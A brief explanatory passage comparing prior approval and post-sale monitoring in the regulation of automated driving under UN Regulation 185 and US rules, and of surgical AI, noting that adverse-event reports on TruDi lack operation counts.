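Prior approval works best for weaknesses that a careful reader or a few hundred tests can find, such as a missing fog monitor or an unprotected update system. Rare failures require monitoring after the sale. UN Regulation 185 uses both, while US federal rules for automated driving rely almost entirely on monitoring. The US reviews surgical AI before sale, but its later monitoring is weak because adverse-event reports like those on TruDi don't include the number of operations.
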